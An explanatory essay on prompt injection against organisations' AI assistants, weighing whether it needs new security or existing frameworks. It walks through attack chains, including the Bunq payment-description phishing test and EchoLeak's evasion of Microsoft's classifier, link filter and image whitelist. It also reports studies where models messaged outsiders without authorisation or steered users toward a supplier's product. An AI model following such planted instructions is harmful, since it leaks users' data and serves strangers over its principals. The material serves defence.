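# Prompt injection against organisations' AI assistants, and how it differs from traditional cybersecurity threats

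## How an AI assistant can be given instructions by a stranger

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions the software's operator or user did not authorise. It concerns any organisation that runs an AI assistant, a product built on such a model that answers requests using the organisation's data and, often, its tools. Many assistants process incoming email, web pages, invoices or customer messages, so anyone who can write one of those can get text into the model's input.

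The attacker does not need a stolen password or an infected device. Much of organisations' computer security guards against those two things, so specialists disagree about how much of it still applies and what sort of threat prompt injection is.

### How an assistant puts an answer together

When an employee asks a finance assistant about a company's cash flow, ordinary software searches the documents available to the assistant for relevant passages. The assistant's developer has written a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that describes the assistant's job and its limits. The software joins the system prompt, the question and the passages into a single sequence of text, which it passes to the model. The context window is all the text a model works from when it produces its next output, whoever wrote that text. In an example from NIST (2025), the United States standards institute,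 a financial assistant's context contains a short system prompt, an earlier question and its answer, a new question and two retrieved documents.

The model continues this sequence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model makes no distinction at this level between instructions and data. It only predicts a likely next token from the text so far. The system prompt works by making some continuations more likely than others, and a sentence in a retrieved document can do the same. NIST attributes many of these applications' weaknesses to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels.

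Developers label which text comes from the system prompt and which from the user, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Labels and training change how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction, but the model still receives that instruction in the same sequence as everything else.

Besides answers for the user, the model can output tool calls. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs, for example to search mail, open a web address or run code. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, picks out the call, executes it and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent is an assistant that carries out several such steps without a person directing each one. Every step can bring in more text from outside, and that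 text can influence the next call. Some agents also store notes between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a document retrieved during a routine web search can corrupt those notes and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

### Direct and indirect injection

The earliest public examples were direct, meaning the attacker typed the text into the application himself. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. A day later the software developer Simon Willison named the flaw after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) observed that developers were building products by adding a user's text to the end of their own instructions. Preamble's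 *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the firm's own private report of the problem to 3 May, more than four months earlier. Within days of the naming, members of the public were making a recruitment company's Twitter bot post nonsense and threats. On 16 September, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably.

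In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, a more serious attack than making a bot embarrass its owner by posting nonsense. The attacker does not have to be the person typing. Someone with no access to the assistant can place instructions in content that it will process. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar could summarise the web page a user was viewing, and the researchers found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

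Greshake and colleagues also set out how such text might travel:

- An attacker can leave it on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository and wait for a search to retrieve it.
- An attacker can send it, for example in an email to someone whose mail program uses an assistant.
- An attacker can trick a user into pasting it. Here the user does the typing, but a stranger wrote the words.
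- An attacker can disguise it, by placing it in an image, by encoding it, or by planting a short text that makes the model fetch a longer one.

David C gives an example from recruiting. A company has an assistant score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate adds hidden text to the CV that instructs the model to approve the application, and the model does so. The candidate did this without logging in to anything, by sending a CV as the company had asked applicants to do.

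NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker is the system's main user and can send it queries, while an indirect attacker controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the system will take in. The indirect type is the greater threat to an organisation because the attacker works through another person's session and gains that person's access. A direct attacker usually has an account, leaves a trail under it and, in a well-built system, can reach only what that account can reach. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used series of guides to software security, counts an injection as direct even when a user triggers the unintended behaviour by accident.

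### Why a jailbreak is something else

A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about in a post distinguishing the two. *The science and art of jailbreaking chatbots* quotes his test, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text together. Coaxing forbidden material out of a bare chatbot doesn't count, because nobody has joined the two kinds of text. In a June 2026 Hacker News discussion titled *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (tvissers, 2026), Willison called his choice of the name "prompt injection" a mistake, partly because newcomers take it to mean feeding bad prompts to a model.

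The standards bodies have not adopted his distinction. OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and NIST treats it as a kind of direct prompting attack. According to SC Media, OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and separated direct from indirect injection more clearly only by 2025. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* offers a way to reconcile the two usages by treating a jailbreak as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others.

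For an organisation, the narrower usage is more practical. An assistant can acceptably forward last month's invoices when the finance director asks, but doing so is harmful when the request comes from a stranger's email. Training a model to refuse dangerous content does not address this. In an interview with Willison, the analyst firm RedMonk describes the common error as confusing moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security, which stops an attack from leaking private data or setting off the wrong tool. A buyer can therefore learn little about prompt injection from a supplier's figures on how rarely its model produces offensive text.

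### A two-cent transfer

Vissers and Van hamme, who work for the security firm Blue41, describe a test that shows the whole sequence on a small scale in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (29 April 2026). Bunq is an online bank with, by their count, more than 20 million customers. Its assistant, Finn (bunq, *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*, 2026), answers customers' questions inside the banking app.

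The tester, playing the attacker, sent the target customer €0.02 and wrote the injected text in the transfer's description field. He didn't need to do anything else. Later the customer opened the app and asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions. The assistant's software fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and placed them in the context window. The model followed the instructions in the description, and its reply contained a phishing message, which imitates a trusted sender to obtain login details or money. This one posed as a request from the bank to log in again.

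Vissers and Van hamme do not publish the bank's system prompt, but an assistant of this kind normally has one. On that footing the context window held text by at least five authors:

| Text in the context window | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The bank's developers |
| Question about recent transactions | The customer |
| Dates and amounts | The bank's payment system |
| Descriptions of ordinary payments | Shops, employers, friends |
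| Description of the €0.02 transfer | The attacker |

The attacker needed an account to pay from and the customer's account details, which people routinely give out to receive money. He never directly accessed the customer's phone or password, the bank's servers or the assistant. He installed no malware, and he did not have to telephone or write to the customer. Unlike a phishing email, the message appeared in the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions.

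Bunq already had filters against this, but they failed. Vissers and Van hamme report that the filter flagged a crude injection with high confidence, but that a more careful one looked much like any other payment description when the filter examined it alone. One participant in the Hacker News discussion counted 132 characters in the injection, within the 140 that a standard euro transfer allows. The firm says that it discussed several remedies with the bank, including showing the model fewer transaction fields and restricting the links it can produce, and that the two together confirmed that the chosen fixes worked. It does not say which ones the bank adopted.

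The test was a proof of concept, and the only detailed account of it comes from a company that sells monitoring for AI agents. *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*, Blue41's version of the account without the bank's name, ends with an invitation to book a call. Both versions give the sum as €0.02 in the text, but a caption in the unnamed version gives €0.01. Readers on Hacker News complained that the firm had shown no proof that the attack worked, and by 11 June 2026 several had found that the original page was gone. Neither version reports that a customer lost money, and the message alone would not have emptied an account, because the customer still had to believe it and act on it. In the Hacker News discussion, tvissers conceded that the attack was not a one-click takeover, but added that any question that made the assistant fetch recent transactions would bring the attacker's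 text into the context window.

These are good reasons not to treat the case as evidence of how often such attacks happen or how profitable they are. The mechanism is better supported, because Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated it on Bing Chat three years earlier, using a web page instead of a bank transfer, and published their demonstrations for others to check.

### What a security programme normally looks for

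Most large organisations already run similar security programmes. Users prove who they are, usually with a password and a second factor such as a code on a phone. An IT department manages the laptops and phones and can lock any that are lost. Technicians install updates that fix known security flaws in software. Firewalls and mail filters block traffic that looks dangerous, and staff take courses on recognising fraudulent messages. A security team monitors the logs, which record who did what on which machine, for signs that an intruder has got past the other defences.

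This work rests on the usually unstated assumption that harmful acts come from a compromised account, device or program. A login from an unfamiliar country suggests a stolen password, and an unknown program on a laptop suggests malware. If the right person has logged in on a clean machine and is using approved software within their permissions, the team has little reason to look further.

Banks describe their usual attackers in much the same terms. Silicon Canals' *bunq amps up security* quotes a notice in which bunq warned customers about criminals who try to obtain login details, ask people to install software or persuade them to transfer money themselves. The last method does not fit the assumption, as the industry has long known. DNB, the Dutch central bank, separates payments that a criminal makes without the account holder's consent, for instance through phishing or banking malware,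 from payments that the victim makes or approves under false pretences. In the second case, the criminal deceives the victim without compromising the account or the device.

In the bunq test, checks of this kind would have found nothing wrong until the phishing message appeared. The transfer was valid, the customer had logged in properly, and the assistant fetched records it was meant to fetch. After that, the attack would have followed a familiar pattern, with a customer giving up login details and a criminal using them. An attack through an assistant with more tools could skip that last stage. Greshake and colleagues described this possibility in 2023, using the example of a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, has access to private data and can send email. Chu describes harm that arises from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any one of them.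 The logs in such a case would show a message opened, a file found and a reply sent, all under the employee's own permissions.

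## Whether the assistant is a new kind of target or one more system to secure

Security specialists draw two conclusions from attacks that leave only normal entries in the logs. Some regard the assistant as a new kind of target that needs new safeguards. Others regard it as one more IT system and would secure it with the organisation's existing frameworks, extended where necessary. The answer affects who is responsible for the assistant, which safeguards the organisation buys, and whether it can give the assistant any access to sensitive data.

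### The case for a new kind of target

Those who see a new kind of target point out that the assistant combines an employee's access with text from strangers.

The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, argues in a report on prompt injection that privileged access to systems and data makes generative AI tools "appealing targets for threat actors", according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). Use of these tools is growing quickly. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

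Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* that assistants enlarge the area open to attack "in ways that traditional security architectures were not designed to handle". *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls indirect prompt injection a class of attack that does not exist in classical software. Its example is a browsing agent that may visit only websites on an approved list. The list keeps the agent away from sites the attacker owns, but it does not help when the attacker can edit a wiki page or leave a comment on an approved site, because the agent is supposed to read those pages.

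In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, Schneier quotes a team that demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against widely used assistants running on Google's Gemini models. The team placed instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and the results included stolen data, unapproved video streaming and control of devices in the user's home. Firstpost's *AI assistants are going rogue* (2025), which reported on experiments with calendar invitations, concluded that AI systems are potential targets as well as tools for attackers.

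The argument also concerns monitoring. *Model Security Is the Wrong Frame* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that an assistant's search through a thousand records to answer a routine question looks like normal traffic between services, not a mass download. If a summary of those records then reaches an attacker, the assistant may not have broken any rule that the monitoring software enforces.

Sometimes stolen data never passes through the company's equipment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The agent sent this request from the provider's servers, so neither the user's browser nor the security software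 on company devices could have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. There was no public evidence of victims.

An AI assistant resembles a web browser in that both hold the user's logins and process strangers' content, and security teams have protected browsers for decades. But the usual attack on a browser depends on a mistake in its code, which an update can remove, while a model that follows a planted instruction is treating it like every other instruction it receives. Whether this difference justifies a separate kind of security depends on how far ordinary safeguards can make up for it, and EchoLeak is the best-documented test of that.

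### EchoLeak, from received email to data leaving

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chat history. Outsiders cannot use it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract data through it by sending one email.

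*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses each step in more detail, but it uses only public information and does not reproduce the attack. The description of the individual steps therefore depends on Aim Labs, whose post also promotes the firm's own protective product. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw existed and listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

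The attack began with a text-only email, which the attacker could send from any address. Microsoft had a classifier trained to recognise and block injected instructions before they reached the model. The email got past it because the instructions appeared to be meant for the employee and did not mention an AI.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question about work and Copilot's software retrieved the email along with internal documents. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers had written a long email covering many subjects employees commonly ask about. The accounts describe the attack as "zero-click", which is accurate in that the employee did not have to open a link or an attachment. The employee did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

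The context window now contained both the attacker's instructions and the company's data. The model followed the instructions, selected the most sensitive information available and wrote it into a web address in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

To get the data out of the company, the attack still had to bypass two more safeguards. One removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link. An ordinary link would have worked only if the employee clicked it, so the researchers made the model present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. The other safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but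 a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address it received was. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using the address that contained the stolen data.

The email also instructed the reader never to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

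Neither account includes logs from an attacked company, so the entries below on mail filtering, endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on laptops and phones) and access control are inferences from how the attack worked.

| Stage | Boundary crossed | Mail filtering | Endpoint protection | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | From an outside sender to the employee's mailbox | A text message without malware | No suspicious program | A mailbox receiving mail |
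| Copilot retrieves it | From the mailbox to a context window that also holds internal documents | No further check | An employee using Copilot | Copilot opening items the employee may open |
| Model follows the instructions | From untrusted text to trusted data | No further check | Nothing, as the model runs on Microsoft's servers | No request for additional access |
| Browser loads the image | From the company to the attacker's server, by way of Teams | No further check | A browser contacting a Microsoft address | No check on where the contents of an answer go |

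Each of these controls would have checked the part of the attack it was responsible for and correctly found no malware, stolen login or forbidden file access. The failure was in the safeguards Microsoft had built into Copilot.

The attack left traces, however. The email was long and moved between unrelated subjects, and the request to Teams contained the address of an unknown server. A security team that knew about the method could have searched for either. Ravia considers such an email very hard, though not impossible, to identify as malicious.

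### Who was harmed and how Microsoft fixed it

No customer is known to have lost data. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marks the flaw as not exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the same finding on 14 June 2025, three days after publication, in an assessment attached to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft runs the service and can examine it in ways outsiders cannot, which makes these statements more credible, but all of them probably depend on what Microsoft was able to see.

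Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type. It worked against a commercial product, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and parts of it had precedents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack too, an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, but the user had to click the link, a step EchoLeak removed. Willison (2025), in a short post on the day of the disclosure, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

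Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May 2025, after partial measures that spring, and published the advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs knew of no setting that customers' administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping the less common links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that it introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of messages from outside the organisation, although these leave out some relevant information.

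### The case for existing frameworks

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the fullest official statement of the opposing view. The directorate wrote it with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced the document's release on 1 May 2026.

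The agencies tell organisations to handle AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. Organisations can therefore apply principles they already know, such as layered defences, identity and access controls, continuous monitoring and incident response planning.

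A company that adds its assistant to an existing security programme already has people who know which systems hold sensitive data and who may use them. If it treats the assistant as a special case, it may leave the work to an innovation team with no experience of access reviews or incident response. The agencies also want organisations to have the basics in place before they introduce agents, and an appendix lists them, including strong authentication, short-lived credentials and tested incident plans.

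The agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. A purchasing agent can use the finance, email and contract systems. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to it gains the power to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices when an organisation sets up the agent. A customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so it continues to trust a scheduling component after an attacker has taken control of it.
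- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in unexpected or exploitable ways. An agent that installs software updates receives a request to install one and also clear the firewall logs. It does both, although the person asking does not belong to the privileged IT group.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. One agent's error spreads to others, and an agent under strain selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system.
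- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish why something happened. Several agents handle a payment, the payment is wrong, and the logs do not reveal which agent caused it.

Prompt injection is not one of the five. The agencies mention it among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, and give the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. They add that a web search can bring injected text into the context window. They list injection again under behaviour risks, as a way to make an agent perform unauthorised actions. Their recommendations include filters for injected instructions, and they say that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

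Press summaries have made the agencies' guidance sound more definite about prompt injection than it is. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* says, while summarising the guidance, that some companies admit the problem may never be solved. The reporter added that point, and the agencies make no such prediction. ASIS International's *Security Agencies Issue Guidance on Safely Implementing Agentic AI Capabilities* overstates in the opposite direction, saying that attackers need no new skills or types of attack. The agencies say only that attackers can use existing AI and cyber methods, and prompt injection is one of those AI methods.

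Naynesh Patel, a managing director for cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, holds a similar view. He argues in TechTarget's *Why conversational AI is redefining your security perimeter* that most data security failures are failures of identity and governance, not of models. He was mainly discussing employees who paste confidential material into chatbots, so his remark is weaker evidence about attacks by outsiders.

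EchoLeak itself provides better evidence for this side. Reddy and Gujral matched every stage of it to controls in the catalogue that NIST publishes for US government systems, without needing a new category. They list input validation, spam protection and monitoring for the incoming email, and least privilege for its retrieval alongside internal documents. They put the link, the image and the Teams address under information flow control and network boundary protection, and the instruction to conceal the email under audit records.

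The catalogue correctly identifies what an organisation needs at that stage, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to achieve it. Input validation is simple for a date field, because a program can reject anything that isn't a date. No comparable rule identifies a harmful sentence in an email, and Microsoft's attempt to detect such sentences was the first safeguard to fail.

### Whether the repair makes EchoLeak an ordinary flaw

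Researchers reported EchoLeak privately, and Microsoft fixed it before the public learned of it, much as it would with any other flaw. Two of the failures were also familiar. A filter failed to catch a valid way of writing a link, and a list of trusted sites included a service that would contact untrusted ones. Ravia calls the attack a combination of traditional and AI vulnerabilities.

These facts suggest that established security work is still useful here. A stricter list of permitted sites would have stopped the automatic leak even if the model had followed every instruction in the email. In a table comparing possible defences, Reddy and Gujral likewise expect strict site lists to prevent a leak that requires no click, and they expect labels on untrusted text to fail against it. But the table is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and elsewhere in the paper they write that firmly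 separating trusted and untrusted text could have blocked the attack.

The repair closed the route Aim Labs had found, but the model still received outsiders' text and the company's data in one sequence. Related flaws soon followed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one in the consumer version of Copilot, where a safeguard against leaks checked only the first request in a series. The flaw did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

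SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in June 2026, did affect the business product. Taler, who also found Reprompt, reports in *SearchLeak* (2026) that an attacker could steal emails, meeting details and the one-time codes that protect logins if the victim clicked a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that filters might miss the link because it led to a Microsoft address. The attack again combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws, including a timing error in how the page displayed its contents. The Next Web noted that it worked despite the business version's additional safeguards. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists another crafted-link flaw, which Microsoft patched in August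 2026.

A flaw can keep recurring without being a new kind of flaw. SQL injection has appeared in one product after another for decades, although programmers know how to prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Prompt injection has no equally reliable defence.

The official record of EchoLeak, as shown by GCVE, places it in the general class for injection flaws, which covers software that fails to neutralise "special elements" before passing text on. In a database query, those elements include quotation marks and semicolons. The class describes the result of EchoLeak well enough, but the remedy it implies is not available, because an email in plain English contains no special elements to neutralise.

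The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because an organisation can accept that the mechanism is new and still give the problem to its existing security team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's warning that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, and five months later it co-signed the advice to keep AI security within existing frameworks. The EchoLeak repair also supports combining the two positions. Ordinary engineering removed one way for data to leave, but the repair is not evidence that Copilot's model had stopped following strangers' instructions.

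### What the restriction to low-risk tasks concedes

As a condition of their advice, the six agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could simplify or abolish a repetitive process before giving it to an agent.

This can look like an admission that existing controls are insufficient, but defenders of existing frameworks can reply that limiting the use of an immature technology is itself an ordinary control. A hospital may keep an untested device off the network that serves its patients without deciding that the device requires a new branch of security. On this reading, the agencies have applied standard risk management and found the current risk too high for sensitive work.

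The reply is sound, but supporters of the frameworks might want more from them. An organisation can use them to decide when to avoid a risk, but not yet to learn how to give an agent sensitive work safely. The agencies say this is because agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems and governance designed for people does not always transfer to them. They also warn that existing catalogues of threats may miss attacks unique to agents, and that weaknesses in current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

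The document is also not entirely consistent about how long the restriction should last. The introduction says "only" low-risk tasks, but the conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks, and other passages recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. The document even includes rules for high-stakes actions, which a person must approve. The restriction is probably provisional, since the agencies want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour until "security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". They give no date for that.

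EchoLeak shows a further problem with the restriction, because an assistant can be risky even when its task is as modest as summarising an employee's recent emails. The danger came from a stranger's email combined with everything else Copilot could retrieve while answering. An organisation that sorted its assistants by the importance of their tasks could have approved Copilot. To notice the danger, it would have had to ask what data Copilot could reach and whose text it would process.

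The attack also did not require the assistant to act with much independence. Copilot answered a question, and the browser sent the data out when it tried to display the answer. Copilot did not plan a series of actions or send a message. The agencies recommend human approval for certain high-impact actions, including outgoing network traffic, which would cover this case in principle, but few people would think of an image in an answer as outgoing traffic that needs approval. Only Microsoft, as the operator of the service, could have added the check.

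That division of responsibility leaves a gap in the advice to extend an existing security programme. The agencies address developers, vendors and operators separately, so they do not overlook suppliers. But a customer who had followed every recommendation for operators and used Copilot with a normal mailbox would still have depended on Microsoft's filters. The customer could have reduced the damage by limiting the files Copilot could retrieve, but could not have repaired the link filter or removed the Teams service from Microsoft's list.

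### Four questions on which the views part

Supporters of both views agree that prompt injection is possible and that organisations should limit what an assistant can access. They still disagree on four questions, both with each other and with people who compare the assistant to a misused deputy or a deceived employee, or the injected text to malware.

- Can models or filters stop injected instructions? If better training and classifiers can reduce successful attacks to a negligible number, prompt injection will become one more flaw that suppliers manage through updates. If a determined attacker can always find wording that works, as the researchers did with Microsoft's classifier, organisations must assume that some attacks will succeed.
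- Can limits on access contain an attack that has succeeded? Restrictions on data, tools and outgoing traffic do not depend on the model's judgement. The dispute is about whether an assistant that is restricted enough to be safe can still do the work for which the organisation bought it.
- How much real attack is there? EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations, with no known victims. An organisation should spend more on this threat if criminals already use it regularly than if researchers are still its main practitioners, but attacks that leave normal logs are also difficult to count.
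- Which routines of a security programme still work? Microsoft could repair EchoLeak through its usual process for software flaws, while mail filtering, endpoint protection and access control would probably have found nothing wrong. An organisation needs to know which of its routines it can apply to an assistant unchanged, which it must adapt, and where it has none that fits.

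## The view that the assistant is a deputy that can always be confused

A programmer who builds a database query correctly can rule out SQL injection in that query. In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that developers of AI assistants cannot rule out prompt injection in a comparable way. He has noticed that many people with web security experience liken the two attacks, and he considers this dangerous because it suggests that developers can prevent both. He would rather compare the assistant to a "confused deputy", a program that can be led to use its privileges for someone who lacks them.

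He accepts that the two flaws look alike, since in both a system treats an outsider's data as an instruction. His objection is about the remedy, and a small example of each flaw shows why.

### A database query and a CV

Suppose a recruiter's website lets staff look up applicants by surname. The software inserts whatever the user types into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases:

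```
SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE surname = '[text from the form]'
```

The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. If a user types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the surname after the O, and the database parses "Brien" as part of the command, which only causes an error. But an attacker can type an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, such as a condition that is true of every row, and the database will return every applicant's details.

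In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a placeholder in it and sends the surname separately:

```
SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE surname = ?
```

The database analyses the command before it receives the surname. By then the command can only search one table and compare one column with one value. The database treats an apostrophe in the surname as an ordinary character, so a search for O'Brien finds the O'Briens. A search for the attacker's text finds nobody, because no applicant has a surname like that. This protection works even if the programmer never thought of the attack.

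Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, say this remedy is possible because SQL's grammar lets a program distinguish the command from the value. They see the same pattern in other old flaws, including those that let an outsider's text run as code in a web page. In each case, separating commands from data by design worked better than trying to spot malicious input.

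In David C's recruiting example, the instruction to score the CV corresponds to the SQL command, and the CV with its hidden sentence to the surname. To copy the database's solution, the developer would need to fix the instruction's meaning first, then supply the CV as a value that could not change it. A language model has no separate step for fixing that meaning, because it receives the instruction and the CV in one sequence.

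The developer can put the CV between tags and tell the model that everything inside them is data, which David C agrees can help. But the tags and the statement are just more text for the model to process, whereas the question mark in the SQL command determines what the database does. The model also has to interpret the CV to score it, while the database can leave the surname uninterpreted.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

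The idea of the confused deputy comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with minor details changed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. So that the compiler could save these statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

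One customer entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers making the compiler check file names but finds no rule that works. Customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, someone might have legitimate access to the home directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. He attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote the statistics with its own permission and the debugging output with the customer's, but it had no way to indicate which permission a request relied on.

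Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's. If the compiler asked to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the system would refuse. This dealt with the original problem, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system controlled access to things other than files.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the right to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the customer would provide another for the debugging output. Customers cannot provide a capability they do not have, so typing the name of the billing file would achieve nothing. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a modern version, in which the program that starts the compiler opens the output file itself and passes the open file on.

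### Why the cure does not carry over to a language model

Both of Hardy's remedies rely on the compiler's programmer knowing, as he wrote each part, whom it acted for. The part that saved statistics acted for Tymshare and the part that saved debugging output acted for the customer, so he could attach the right authority to each.

An assistant's model does not process the employee's requests separately from a stranger's. A tool call that forwards a file looks the same whether the employee's question or an email prompted it. This is what David C means when he calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only make a model's confusion less likely or less harmful.

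Models can confuse one person's authority with another's even when nobody is attacking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's figure fell to 12% and the other two models' figures fell to zero. The scenarios did not test whether this limit would hold against someone trying to get around it.

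An assistant can also serve the wrong party without exceeding its permissions. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a supplier controlled only the content about its own product. Instructions in that content directed a GPT-5 assistant to promote the product, relate it to the user's needs and offer help with adopting it. The share of cases in which the user chose the product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points respectively in three test environments. The users were themselves language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. Capabilities would have made no difference, because the supplier exploited the assistant's discretion over what to recommend, and the assistant opened nothing it wasn't permitted to open.

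### What an organisation should do if the risk is permanent

David C wants security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. No product will remove it, and he advises buyers to be wary of any supplier that claims to "stop" it. Designers of an assistant that can use tools should work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools. They should then rely mainly on safeguards that do not depend on the model, such as reducing its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

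In his recruiting example, if the assistant only suggests a score and a recruiter reads every CV before any decision, the hidden sentence may gain an unsuitable candidate a more favourable reading. If the assistant can also open other applicants' files and send email, the designers have to assume that any applicant could do the same. An employer could reasonably accept the first arrangement and decline the second, even though the assistant's main task is the same in both. Making the same assumption about outsiders would have revealed the danger in EchoLeak, which a restriction to low-risk tasks could have missed.

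### SQL injection has a complete fix but has not disappeared

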